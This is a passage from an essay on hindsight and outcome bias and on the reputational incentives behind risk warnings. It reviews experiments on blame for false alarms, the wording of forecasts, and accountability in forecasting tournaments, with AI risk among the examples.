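The experiment closest to the dam example comes from legal research. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river through the winter and raise the bridge if ice threatened to block the water. A flood would cost $1 million. The students had to support the precaution if they thought the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%, the ratio *C*/*L* from the warning rule. American courts use the same comparison to define negligence.

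Twenty-five students heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% of them wanted the city to hire the bridge operator. The other 51 heard nearly identical evidence presented as a trial, after the city had saved money by not hiring the operator and a barge had jammed under the bridge, flooding a bakery. In this second group, 57% found the city liable. They also gave higher estimates of the yearly flood risk than the first group, even though the judge had told them to consider only what the city could have known beforehand.

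For about half of the trial group, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. This made little difference. Of those who heard the warning, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski note that similar methods had worked in earlier studies where people had to state reasons for other outcomes, not just think about them. A review board could require its members to state such reasons before they vote.

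Some of the gap may have other causes. The planners at the hearing had to decide what to do, while the students at the trial had to decide whom to blame. The students also heard nothing about the plaintiff's burden of proof, and hearing about it might have made them more cautious. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that the planners may have been the biased group, because people may underestimate a danger that has not yet happened. The experiment cannot show which group judged the risk correctly. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* points out that it also cannot separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, since both make people judge earlier conduct more harshly.

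None of the students judged a city that had hired the operator and then had no flood, so the experiment provides evidence that people judge misses harshly but not about how they judge false alarms. Kamin and Rachlinski expected the bias to make cities and companies spend too much on safety, because any precaution they leave out might later look negligent. An official who relied only on this experiment would warn more often.

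### When the outcome is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey told people everything the decision-maker knew, so the result gave them no good reason to change their judgment, but the public rarely has that information about an official. In an invented example, one official in five neglects inspections, and dams fail 10% of the time under careless officials and 2% under careful ones. When a dam fails, the chance that the official was careless rises from 20% to 56%. Residents would then be right to suspect the official, but they would be wrong nearly half the time if they treated the suspicion as proof.

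The *Columbia Law Review* article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have not thought systematically about when an outcome is evidence of an earlier risk or of the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey say that results matter more when decision-makers have reasons to mislead people about what they knew. An official who kept the engineers' figure and her reasons private has little ground to object if people draw conclusions from the flood. Publishing them before the spring floods would have left the public less to infer from the outcome.

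### Which wording audiences reward

Speakers who expect to be judged by results might protect themselves by sounding confident and hoping to be right, or by sounding unsure so that they cannot be proved wrong. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney et al., 2019) compared how people rated confident and cautious advisers before and after learning how well the advisers had performed. At first, people rated the confident advisers higher. After learning that the performance did not match the confidence, they rated advisers who had expressed confidence in words below the cautious ones. But advisers who had expressed it only through their manner kept their advantage, apparently because nobody could point to a false claim. An official who says that a dam will hold would therefore risk more than one who only looks confident.

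People may also think less of a speaker who sounds unsure, but this depends on how the speaker expresses the uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) gave people advice about an uncertain event, let them make their own forecasts and asked them to rate the advice. People thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice to the one who claimed certainty. They seem to have disliked an adviser's lack of confidence more than uncertainty in the forecast. "The risk is 5%, and I am confident in that estimate" should therefore be received better than "it is hard to say".

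A forecaster who gives a dam a 5% chance of failing can still lose credibility if it fails. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) asked people to rate a communicator again after an event with a low stated probability had happened. The communicator lost less credibility when the forecast had been a number, whether a single figure or a range, than when it had been a word such as "unlikely". Later work by Jenkins and Harris suggests that "unlikely" harms credibility because it directs attention to the event not happening, while "a small chance" directs attention to the possibility that it will.

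These findings give honest speakers a reason to use numbers, which are also more useful to a town deciding whether to evacuate. They also show evasive speakers the advantage of vague wording. A speaker who says "There is a chance of flooding" draws attention to a possible flood without committing to a probability, so she can cite the statement if the dam breaks and not mention it otherwise.

### Pleasing observers who share the bias

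Psychologists usually call a choice an error if it departs from the rules of logic or probability. In *Reputational Rationality Theory* (2023), the psychologist Charles Dorison argues that this standard ignores how observers react. He argues that a biased choice can be sensible if observers reward the bias. They may reward it because they like people who choose as they would, or because they take the choice as a sign of good character.

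*A reputational perspective on rational framing effects* (Dorison, 2022) applies the argument to choices that depend on wording. In a well-known example by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One plan saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain plan. But most prefer the gamble when the certain plan is described as one in which 400 people will die. An official who ignores the wording will choose the same plan under either description, and under one of them her choice will disappoint most of her audience.

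In three experiments with nearly 2,000 American adults, Dorison and Heller (2022) had observers judge people who chose between a safe option and a gamble. Observers thought less of people who chose the safe option when the choice was described in terms of losses, and less of people who gambled when it was described in terms of gains. The wording affected the observers' own preferences, and they marked down anyone who disagreed with them, in some cases at a financial cost to that person. A decision-maker who chose the same option under both descriptions, as textbooks recommend, therefore lost standing under one of them.

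In another paper, *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers trust people who stick with a failing course of action. The full title describes such people as "trusted and trustworthy", so the observers may have been picking up a real sign of character. An official who has called the dam safe might keep her supporters' trust by repeating the claim in March, after new cracks appear. Her steadiness could be dangerous here even if it is a virtue in other matters.

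These experiments measure what observers reward, and Dorison presents his theory mainly as one about observers. The experiments cannot show that an official who follows public opinion does so to protect her reputation, since she may share the public's bias. The theory also needs to predict which biases an audience will reward. Otherwise, almost any mistake could be explained afterward as a strategy for pleasing some audience.

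Some evidence suggests that people consider how a decision will later be judged, possibly by themselves, when they make it. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. By that pattern, an official would be keener to raise a dam's chance of holding from 85% to 95% than from 35% to 45%, though both repairs reduce the chance of failure equally. Lewis and Simmons attribute the pattern to "prospective outcome bias", in which people prefer decisions that they expect to look good once the result is known, as spending on repairs would if the dam then held.

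### From the laboratory to voters, boards and courts

In all these experiments, participants see the decision and its outcome a few minutes apart. Outside the laboratory, people forget most forecasts, and someone chooses which ones to bring up again. A journalist who searches for reassuring statements after a flood will find the official's, but few reporters search for earlier flood warnings after a dry spring. Experiments that use stories about a single decision cannot measure this selection, which may affect the official's reputation more than the strength of people's hindsight bias does. Written accounts can also pass the bias on. Wikipedia articles, for example, tend to make an event look more foreseeable after it has happened.

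Voters also differ from the online participants because they judge an official on many matters at once, often through party loyalty, and some have lost a house. We cannot infer from a rating of 0.45 on a seven-point scale how many of them would vote her out. Company directors, unlike survey participants, may have known the decision-maker for years and can ask for the papers she had at the time. That should help them separate luck from judgement, but they may also have approved her decision and need someone else to blame.

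Experience and high stakes do not seem to eliminate the bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which professional basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons and other doctors. They also cite studies in which adults called for jury service showed much the same pattern as students.

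Real trials have lawyers on both sides, rules of evidence and discussion among jurors. When Kamin and Rachlinski wrote, nobody knew whether discussion weakened or strengthened hindsight bias. They also point out that most civil cases settle before trial. Lawyers negotiating a settlement have to estimate how a jury would see the accident, so the hindsight bias they expect from jurors may raise what a city pays even if the case never reaches a jury.

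## Experiments on who is willing to warn

In ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola and colleagues examined whether people hold back warnings because they expect blame if the danger never comes. This is a working paper and may not have been peer reviewed, but its data, materials and preregistrations are public.

### Warning under one's own name

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that a new and extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions of people and do billions of dollars of economic damage. The experts could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all this harm, but the money would be wasted if no virus emerged. Under the rule that a warning is worth giving when *pL* is greater than *C*, they should give the warning.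 Even if the virus killed only one million people, the vaccine would save 50,000 lives on average, at $200,000 each.

The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On average, the named group was less willing to warn (4.56 versus 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7) and more concerned about being blamed (4.12 versus 2.90).

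The gap in willingness is statistically significant but modest. If the groups were about equal in size, the reported significance level implies a *d* of at least 0.33. At that minimum, a typical anonymous participant was more willing to warn than about 63% of the named ones. The named group's average was still above the midpoint of the scale, so being named made people less willing to warn but not unwilling on average. The assurance about decision-makers also limits what the study can show. In real life an anonymous warning usually carries less weight because the audience can't check who is behind it, and the study didn't measure that effect on listeners.

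These participants spoke more freely when nobody could identify them, as we would expect if they feared being proved wrong. But anonymity also protects someone who gives a warning from reporters calling her at home and from threats by people who dislike vaccines, so fear of blame for a false alarm may not fully explain the result.

The second study dealt with part of this problem by varying the chance of being wrong. The researchers asked 539 Americans to imagine a storm that might arrive within three months. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same (1,000,000 and 990,000). In both scenarios, participants were going to warn publicly but could give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously instead. Willingness to pay averaged 3.67 for the unlikely storm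 and 3.24 for the likely one, and fear of blame averaged 4.39 and 3.65, respectively. If participants had simply disliked publicity, the scores should have been the same for both storms.

The storms also differed in size. A storm that kills 100 million people is hard to believe in, so participants may have expected to sound ridiculous as soon as they gave the warning, rather than after three months of good weather. A false alarm is 99 times as likely with the first storm as with the second, yet participants' ratings of their fear of blame rose by only 0.74 points. They were fairly interested in paying for anonymity even when they were almost certain to be right, which means much of that interest must have come from something other than the fear of being proved wrong.

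When 381 people in China answered the storm questions in Mandarin, they were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity and were particularly concerned about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist society care more about what others think of them. But the Chinese participants were also more willing to pay when the storm was 99% likely, and fear of being proved wrong can't explain much of that. People who worried about how the authorities treat those who announce disasters would give the same answers. Giving up a quarter of a month's income may also be harder in one country than in the other.

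### Local politicians and AI researchers

The third study is the only one of the ten with elected officials. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 local policymakers in the United States to imagine that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They would warn the public in a local newspaper article, and were asked whether they would rather publish it anonymously or under their own names.

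Caviola and colleagues report that the policymakers favoured anonymity more when the loss was unlikely. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, which fits that finding only if a higher score meant a stronger preference for signing. If so, the policymakers on average preferred to sign in both cases, since both scores are above the midpoint of 3, but their preference was about a quarter of a point weaker when the loss was unlikely.

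The result doesn't show that politicians would keep quiet, because the scenario had them publish either way. The people in the storm studies had no option to stay silent either. If anything, the result suggests that elected people like to have their names on warnings. Unlike the imaginary virus expert, politicians have voters to impress, and they can use a signed article to show those voters that somebody is watching the budget. This benefit may offset much of the blame they expect.

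The participants in the fourth study were 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They imagined warning society and the government over the next five years about risks from advanced AI, such as job losses, the suffering of AI systems and catastrophic events. One of the two risks was unlikely but severe and the other was likely but only moderately severe, and both were equally important to prepare for. Worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one.

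This sample is the most relevant to statements about AI, but it is unclear when the researchers expected the criticism to come. They may have been thinking of year five, when no catastrophe has happened and people remember who predicted one, or of the following week. Few AI researchers name human extinction as their greatest worry about the technology, so someone who warns of it can expect colleagues to disagree at once.

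*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), an essay on the lessons of cold fusion, calls the second possibility a "reputation trap", in which concern for reputation keeps scientists from listening to mavericks who claim that something important has a small chance of being true. It argues that a fringe view needs less support to deserve a hearing when the stakes are high. It also recommends that scientists watch for "epistemic slurs", which seem to be labels that discredit a view without answering it ("doomer" might be an example in debates about AI).

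The two kinds of fear call for different remedies. Better treatment of people whose warnings came to nothing would reassure a researcher who worries about being proved wrong five years later, but it would do little for one who expects her colleagues to stop taking her seriously as soon as she gives the warning.

### Being the first to speak

Caviola and colleagues also found that people were much more likely to warn of an unlikely, large-scale risk if others had already done so. The proposed explanation is that people don't want to take all the blame for a false alarm. The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model reason the same way, since they share the blame when they are wrong together. Some participants may instead have been learning from others, taking the earlier warnings as a sign that the danger was real.

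If shared blame is the reason, one early speaker can make a great difference. To illustrate this with invented numbers in the threshold formula, suppose each of five experts gives equal weight to credit for a correct warning, blame for a false alarm and blame for a miss, and that warning cannot affect the event. An expert who speaks alone will warn only if she puts the probability of the event above 1/3. If the blame for a false alarm, *f*, is instead split equally among those who have spoken, the *n*th speaker expects a share of only *f*/*n*, and her threshold falls to 1/(2*n* + 1).

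| Order of speaking | Estimate needed | Experts who disagree | Experts who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 35% | 19% |
| Second | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Third | 14% | 15% | 19% |
| Fourth | 11% | 13% | 19% |
| Fifth | 9% | 10% | 19% |

Both groups put the risk at 19% on average. In the group that disagrees, the expert with the 35% estimate speaks first, which makes it safe enough for a second to speak, and eventually all five warn. In the group that agrees, nobody is willing to go first, so the public hears nothing. The group that disagrees would also be silent if the expert with the 35% estimate were absent. Caviola and colleagues simulated this process on a computer and found that differences in belief can start a cascade of warnings. The person who starts one may think the risk is very likely, or may mind the blame less than others do.

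They present the cascade as good news, and it is when the danger is real. But the expert who starts it is the one with the highest estimate of the risk, and she may be the most mistaken. A town that hears five warnings will probably conclude that five experts are very worried, even though the fifth puts the risk at 10% and would have said nothing on her own. The town would learn more if the five experts published their estimates than if they all gave the same warning.

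In another of the ten studies, people were more willing to warn when there was objective evidence for the risk, much as they were when they would not be warning alone. Caviola and colleagues give the example of an asteroid that is fairly visible in the sky. If it misses the Earth, nobody can fault the judgement of the person who pointed it out. When an estimate rests on a long chain of argument, the audience has to trust whoever made it, and that person is the obvious one to blame if nothing happens. The finding supports Grace's suggestion that a fire alarm helps because it gives people something other than their own judgement to point to.

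It also means that people are most reluctant to warn about speculative dangers, which nobody else can notice. Some of that reluctance is healthy. If two experts both put a risk at 5%, one from decades of records and the other from a hunch, a town has good reason to want the second to hesitate before warning.

### Whether warners are right to expect blame

Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial left open how people judge false alarms, which Caviola and colleagues examined in their eighth study. The participants were judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to assess what people could have known at the time. They still thought a decision to warn was less justifiable if the risk had not materialized than if it had. People who expect outcome bias when they warn others therefore seem to be right.

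The study does not show how this blame compares with the blame for failing to warn. Judges may think far worse of an official who said nothing before a disaster than of one who warned of a disaster that never happened.

A cautious official might also fear that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Whether they do is unsettled, according to *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood forecasting. In one survey, people who thought a warning system was accurate trusted the weather agency more and said they would respond differently to its warnings, but other researchers call the "cry wolf" effect a myth. *Socio-meteorology* also cites an argument that weather services' thresholds for issuing warnings make sense only if false alarms damage trust, which would mean that forecasters already act as though they do.

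Warners can reduce the blame for a false alarm by stating the probability. In the ninth study, a person who had warned of a risk that never materialized seemed more trustworthy and less blameworthy if she had said how likely it was. Jenkins, Harris and Lark had found that numbers also protect a forecaster when an event she called unlikely does happen. An official who says a dam has a 5% chance of failing is therefore better off than one who calls failure "a real possibility", whether or not the dam fails.

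A low number might still make the warning less effective, because residents who hear "5%" may decide to stay at home. But Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings of snow and icy roads that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). People have years of experience with icy roads, though, and may treat a 1% chance of an unfamiliar catastrophe quite differently.

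### Silence that somebody may discover

The participants had nothing to lose, and people probably overstate their courage in an imaginary emergency, so their average willingness to warn is a poor guide to what they would do in a real one. The differences between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy, because both groups had the same reason to exaggerate.

A more serious problem is that nobody in the scenarios could be blamed for staying silent. The local policymakers were the only people who knew about the threat to revenue, so no one would have found out if they had kept it to themselves. This sets *b* to zero in the threshold formula, so a speaker who cared only about her standing would have no reason to warn except the hope of credit. For a health minister, fear of blame for a miss may be enough to make her speak, because her staff have told her about the virus in writing and an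 inquiry will read what they wrote. The experiments are therefore a better guide to scientists with an unusual worry than to ministers with a duty to act.

No national official or chief executive took part, and models of reputation do not show whether eminent people would be more timid than the participants. The scenarios also offered no reward for boldness, although a company founder might win investors with a dramatic forecast. Each participant imagined only one warning, but Lukyanov and Vlasova cite work by Klein and Mylovanov in which an adviser with a long career ahead has so many later chances to prove herself that honest advice can become worthwhile again.

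Studies of people with real concerns to report suggest that fear of being wrong is only one reason for silence. For *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists in 19 countries and territories and interviewed 16 of them. Most worked in government health offices. Half said that staff shortages strongly affected whether outbreaks were reported. The survey and interviews also showed that worries about economic and reputational damage discouraged reporting.

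The survey is small, and only 14 of the 27 training programmes and networks approached passed it on, so the results may not hold for epidemiologists in general. Still, most respondents are officials describing their own work. The damage they worry about can follow even an accurate report, because a district that reports a genuine outbreak can lose trade and travellers, and its superiors may resent the person who reported it. An official with that worry would stay silent just as readily when the danger is certain as when it is doubtful.

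In *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study of hospital staff who work in cancer care, a third of the participants feared bad consequences if they spoke up about safety, mostly an angry reaction, a reputation for being "difficult" or a damaged working relationship. Several others had raised concerns before without result and saw no point in trying again. Anonymity might help the first group, but not people who expect to be ignored. Fear of an employer might also explain why at least six current or former OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) anonymously.

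Besides anonymous channels, Caviola and colleagues propose that institutions regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, however unlikely. People might then blame an expert less for naming a danger that never occurred, because she was asked. The idea is plausible, but asking may not be enough. Reporting outbreaks is already part of a field epidemiologist's job, yet Talwar and colleagues found that worries about reputation and economic damage still hinder it.

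## Does holding forecasters to account make them more accurate?

An institution that regularly asks its experts about risks can later hold them to account for what they said. Under outcome accountability, it judges them by whether the result was good. The official at the dam would keep her post if her flood forecasts came true. Under process accountability, it judges them by how they reached their conclusions. Reviewers would ask whether she had read the engineers' report and checked how often similar dams fail, and they would disregard what the river did afterwards. Either kind might improve her forecasts by making her think harder about the dam, or worsen them by making her focus on her reviewers instead.

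### Careful thought and conformity

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment on how people prepare to justify their opinions. Among participants who had not yet taken a position, those who knew the audience's views shifted towards them, while those who didn't considered the matter from more sides and tried to anticipate objections. Participants who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it. If officials behave the same way, one who knows that the mayor wants the spring fair to go ahead will drift towards calling the dam safe. If she has already called it safe, she will mostly look for reasons why she was right.

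Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, increases it or makes no difference. They concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose view they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how they reasoned, and entitled to ask. Few public statements about a contested risk meet these conditions. A minister who speaks about AI usually knows what her party thinks and may already have taken a position.

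*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists studies with mixed results. Accountability has sometimes made people more attentive to evidence against their beliefs and better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. It has also made people hold on to failing projects, attend to irrelevant details and avoid risk. Hall (2015) adds wasted resources and stronger age stereotyping to the harms. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability nearly always affects how people decide, though not always for the better.

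People may conform more in real jobs than in laboratory experiments. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that the people they answered to would accept over information that was more accurate. They may have been sincere. Tetlock and Mellers note that accountability can change either what analysts say or what they think, and an outsider who reads only their reports can't tell which.

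Laboratory experiments had mostly favoured process accountability, which means judging people on how they make decisions rather than on the results. People who had to answer for results tended to persist with losing investments, think less flexibly and make poorer decisions. But the experiments usually lasted a single session and used tasks where good practice reliably led to good results, so participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

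### What a forecasting tournament adds

Forecasting tournaments give people that chance. From 2010 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded a competition between research teams to find better ways to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, won, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean test of a long-range missile before 1 June 2015.

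A question like this has a deadline, and anyone can check the answer afterwards. The forecaster also has to give a number, so they can't hide behind vague wording. Tetlock said at a conference in June 2026 that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He added that high-status forecasters have little reason to give numbers, because the best they can do is tie, and they risk losing status if they are wrong.

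The tournament then scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared penalty described earlier for the gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her average score over many such questions is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She can't change the first part, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by stating the probability she believes. For a 5% risk, a forecaster who says 5% gets an average score of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475, while one who says 0% averages 0.05.

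This argument assumes that a forecaster cares about her average score. If she cares only about coming first, she may do better with extreme forecasts, as in the prize contests that economists have modelled.

### An experiment with 1,850 forecasters

In the tournament's fourth year, the Good Judgment Project compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for reasoning in an experiment with 1,850 volunteers, who could answer up to 137 questions over ten months. The researchers told some forecasters that only accuracy would count, and sent them their scores as questions closed. They told others that only the quality of their reasoning would count. Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making frequent forecasts on the same question. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated the written reasons without seeing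 the probability. The researchers scored a hybrid group equally on accuracy and reasoning, and held a comparison group accountable for neither.

| What the forecasters answered for | Score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |
| Reasoning and accuracy | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.28 |

The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so a forecaster who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have scored 0.50.

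The comparison group did much worse than the others, but accountability may not be the reason. Its members joined after press coverage of earlier tournaments, used a separate platform, and received no training or feedback. Lack of training doesn't seem to explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy scored 0.27. Lack of feedback might explain it, because people who never find out how they did can't correct themselves, whether or not anyone is judging them.

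The researchers assigned the other forecasters at random, so the differences between those groups are more trustworthy. Contrary to the laboratory results, people held accountable for accuracy beat people held accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over the season. But the effect was small (*d* = 0.23), and the gap in individual forecasters' scores was about 0.02. Feedback may again have contributed, because the reasoning group learned how the questions turned out but did not receive its detailed accuracy scores until the season ended.

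Process accountability had a clearer benefit for other forecasters. When they read a justification, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time if its writer was accountable for reasoning, 9.9% if the writer was accountable for both reasoning and accuracy, and 8.2% if the writer was accountable only for accuracy. Across all three groups, about 85% of these changes were improvements. Holding forecasters accountable for both looks like a good compromise for an institution that wants accurate forecasts and reasons that colleagues can use.

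In this tournament, accountability meant that forecasters saw their scores and ranks, and nobody lost a job or faced an inquiry. The tournament also asked many questions whose answers were soon known, which helps people learn from results. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Forecasting harm from AI is likely to be both highly random and politically charged.

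### How long a record a rare event needs

Honest forecasts earn better Brier scores only on average, and when events are rare, that advantage takes a long time to appear. Suppose two forecasters face a series of independent 5% risks, and one always says 5% while the other always says 0%. Each time nothing happens, the forecaster who said 0% scores better by 0.0025. Each time the event happens, the forecaster who said 5% scores better by 0.0975. After 20 questions, there is still a 36% chance that no event has occurred and the forecaster who said 0% has scored better on every question.

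The honest forecaster's average advantage is 0.0025 per question, but the difference between the two forecasters' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.022. The standard error of the average difference is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. The advantage therefore reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 300 questions. That is more questions than two of the ten-month tournaments contain, and every one would have to concern a 5% risk. Even then, the observed difference has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold.

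In general, the number of questions needed is

16*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q* − *p*)²

The score therefore exposes large errors much sooner than small ones. If the true risk is 5% and a forecaster says 30%, about 12 questions are enough to reveal the error. If she says 1%, it takes about 475. Scoring would soon embarrass a forecaster who grossly overstates rare risks, but one who understates them could keep a respectable record for an entire career. Her error could still do serious harm. If a flood would do fifty times as much harm as an evacuation, a town should evacuate at a 5% risk but not at a 1% risk.

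Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive only once, if at all. Suppose one expert says there is a 5% chance that it will lead to a catastrophe by 2040, another says 0%, and no catastrophe happens. The second expert's score is better by 0.0025, which is almost no evidence about who was right. Listeners can compare the two experts' records on other questions, such as how well AI systems will do on tests next year, but skill at those may not carry over. Tetlock and Mellers report that political forecasters who are accurate in one area are only slightly more likely to be accurate in another. They also warn that the methods that best predict short-term moves by individual leaders may not work best for predicting rare, slow changes such as the break-up of a state.

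### Excuses for failed forecasts

A forecast that has clearly failed may still do little harm to an expert's reputation. Tetlock and Mellers, drawing partly on Tetlock's research on political experts, describe how forecasters defend themselves by saying that they were right about the event but wrong about the date, that it almost happened, or that an unforeseeable shock intervened. Some forecasters say they made the right mistake, because underestimating an enemy would have been worse than overestimating it.

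These defences are hard to dismiss because they are sometimes true. Tetlock and Mellers ask whether we should count a specialist as wrong for saying in 1988 that the Soviet Union would fall apart within ten years but not within five. It fell apart in three, but the specialist was still much closer than most colleagues. The prevention paradox is another defence. People still argue about whether the warnings that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 were mistaken, or only looked mistaken because the computers were repaired.

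People who warn about AI and people who doubt the warnings can use the same excuses. An AI researcher whose predicted date has passed can say that she was a little early, and a sceptic who thought that no machine would pass a certain test can say that the test measured the wrong thing. If they offer these explanations only after the forecast has failed, nobody can tell whether they are being honest or saving face.

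Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, propose that opposing camps agree beforehand on what would change their minds and by how much. In their example, people who think China's aims are defensive might lower their confidence from 90% to 75% if its navy acted more aggressively than they had expected. Tetlock and Mellers hope people will find it embarrassing to keep making the same excuses, which would turn concern for reputation into a reason to be accurate, though they do not expect hawks and doves to end up agreeing. The proposal does nothing about experts who refuse to take part, and those with the most prestige to lose have the strongest reason to refuse.

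### How blame for one error leads to the other

Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together warning signs of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence and reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers call this back-and-forth "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for missing a threat starts to warn on weaker evidence, which leads to more false alarms. When critics blame it for those, it demands stronger evidence again and becomes more likely to miss the next threat.

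None of this makes the agency better at telling real threats from harmless events. As an invented example, suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for both kinds of event, and the average is one standard deviation higher for real threats.

| | Real threats it warns of | Harmless cases it warns of |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that fears false alarms | 50% | 16% |
| Same agency after blame for a miss | 84% | 50% |
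| Agency with better evidence | 84% | 16% |

After the scandal, the agency catches many more threats, but it also raises a false alarm in half of the harmless cases. The agency in the bottom row catches just as many threats but raises a false alarm in only 16% of the harmless cases, because its evidence separates threats from harmless cases by two standard deviations instead of one. Blame might give an agency a reason to look for better evidence, but moving the threshold is quicker and easier to show to a committee.

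A lower threshold can be the right response if the public minds misses more than false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers object to agencies setting it in reaction to the latest scandal. They rely on theory and a few examples, not on measurements of agencies' thresholds, and they describe their curves of agency performance as speculative. The two failures may also have had separate causes, such as poor sources in Iraq or political pressure, so we can't conclude that blame for the first led to the second.

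Tetlock and Mellers argue that a rational agency in this position will make its estimates as informative as it honestly can, but as vague and hard to prove wrong as it can get away with. An analyst might write that North Korea's new leaders will probably continue their threats but could become either more hostile or more conciliatory, which would fit almost anything they did. Agencies have defended their refusal to use numbers by saying that numbers look too precise and that each crisis is unique. Tetlock and Mellers reject the first defence, because a reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten. They take the second more seriously and accept that one surprising event doesn't prove an estimate wrong, but they reply that scoring many estimates would show how good the analysts are.

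They also suggest adjusting the scores to reflect how much policymakers mind each kind of error, but a crude adjustment would encourage exaggeration. If a score counted errors 19 times as heavily whenever the event happened, a forecaster who believed the risk was 5% would get her best average score by reporting 50%. It would be safer for forecasters to report their honest probabilities and for elected officials to decide how low a probability justifies action, which is close to the division of labour that Tetlock and Mellers recommend.

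### A prediction market that few analysts used

American intelligence agencies ran their own numerical forecasting system for ten years but hardly used its forecasts. In 2010 they set up a prediction market on their classified network, where traders bought and sold contracts that paid out if an event happened. If a contract that pays $1 sells for $0.60, the traders as a group think the event has about a 60% chance. Samotin and colleagues report that this market, which used points instead of money, collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. The forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited them, and the funding ran out in 2020.

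To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals. Fifteen mentioned bureaucratic politics, 14 mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 thought people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two said the system was hard to use, and only two said its methods were hard to trust.

Fear of being proved wrong accounts for only part of the first category. Some of the 15 said no agency was responsible for bringing such tools into use. One pointed out that the market gave junior and senior analysts an equal voice, which threatened the hierarchy. A few described a fear of exposure. One speculated that mid-level officials would worry that numerical forecasts "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another said analysts fear second-guessing and avoid new techniques that might expose them to criticism. These are mostly opinions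 about other people's motives, from a small group that the researchers found largely through earlier forecasting projects.

Indifference may have mattered as much as the fear of being scored. One interviewee thought most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Even an analyst with no fear of scores would ignore a forecasting tool if nobody who read her reports asked for it. Many of the interviewees who cited a lack of interest thought one senior official could have changed this by demanding the forecasts, which would have given analysts a professional reason to use them.

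### Expert panels on AI progress

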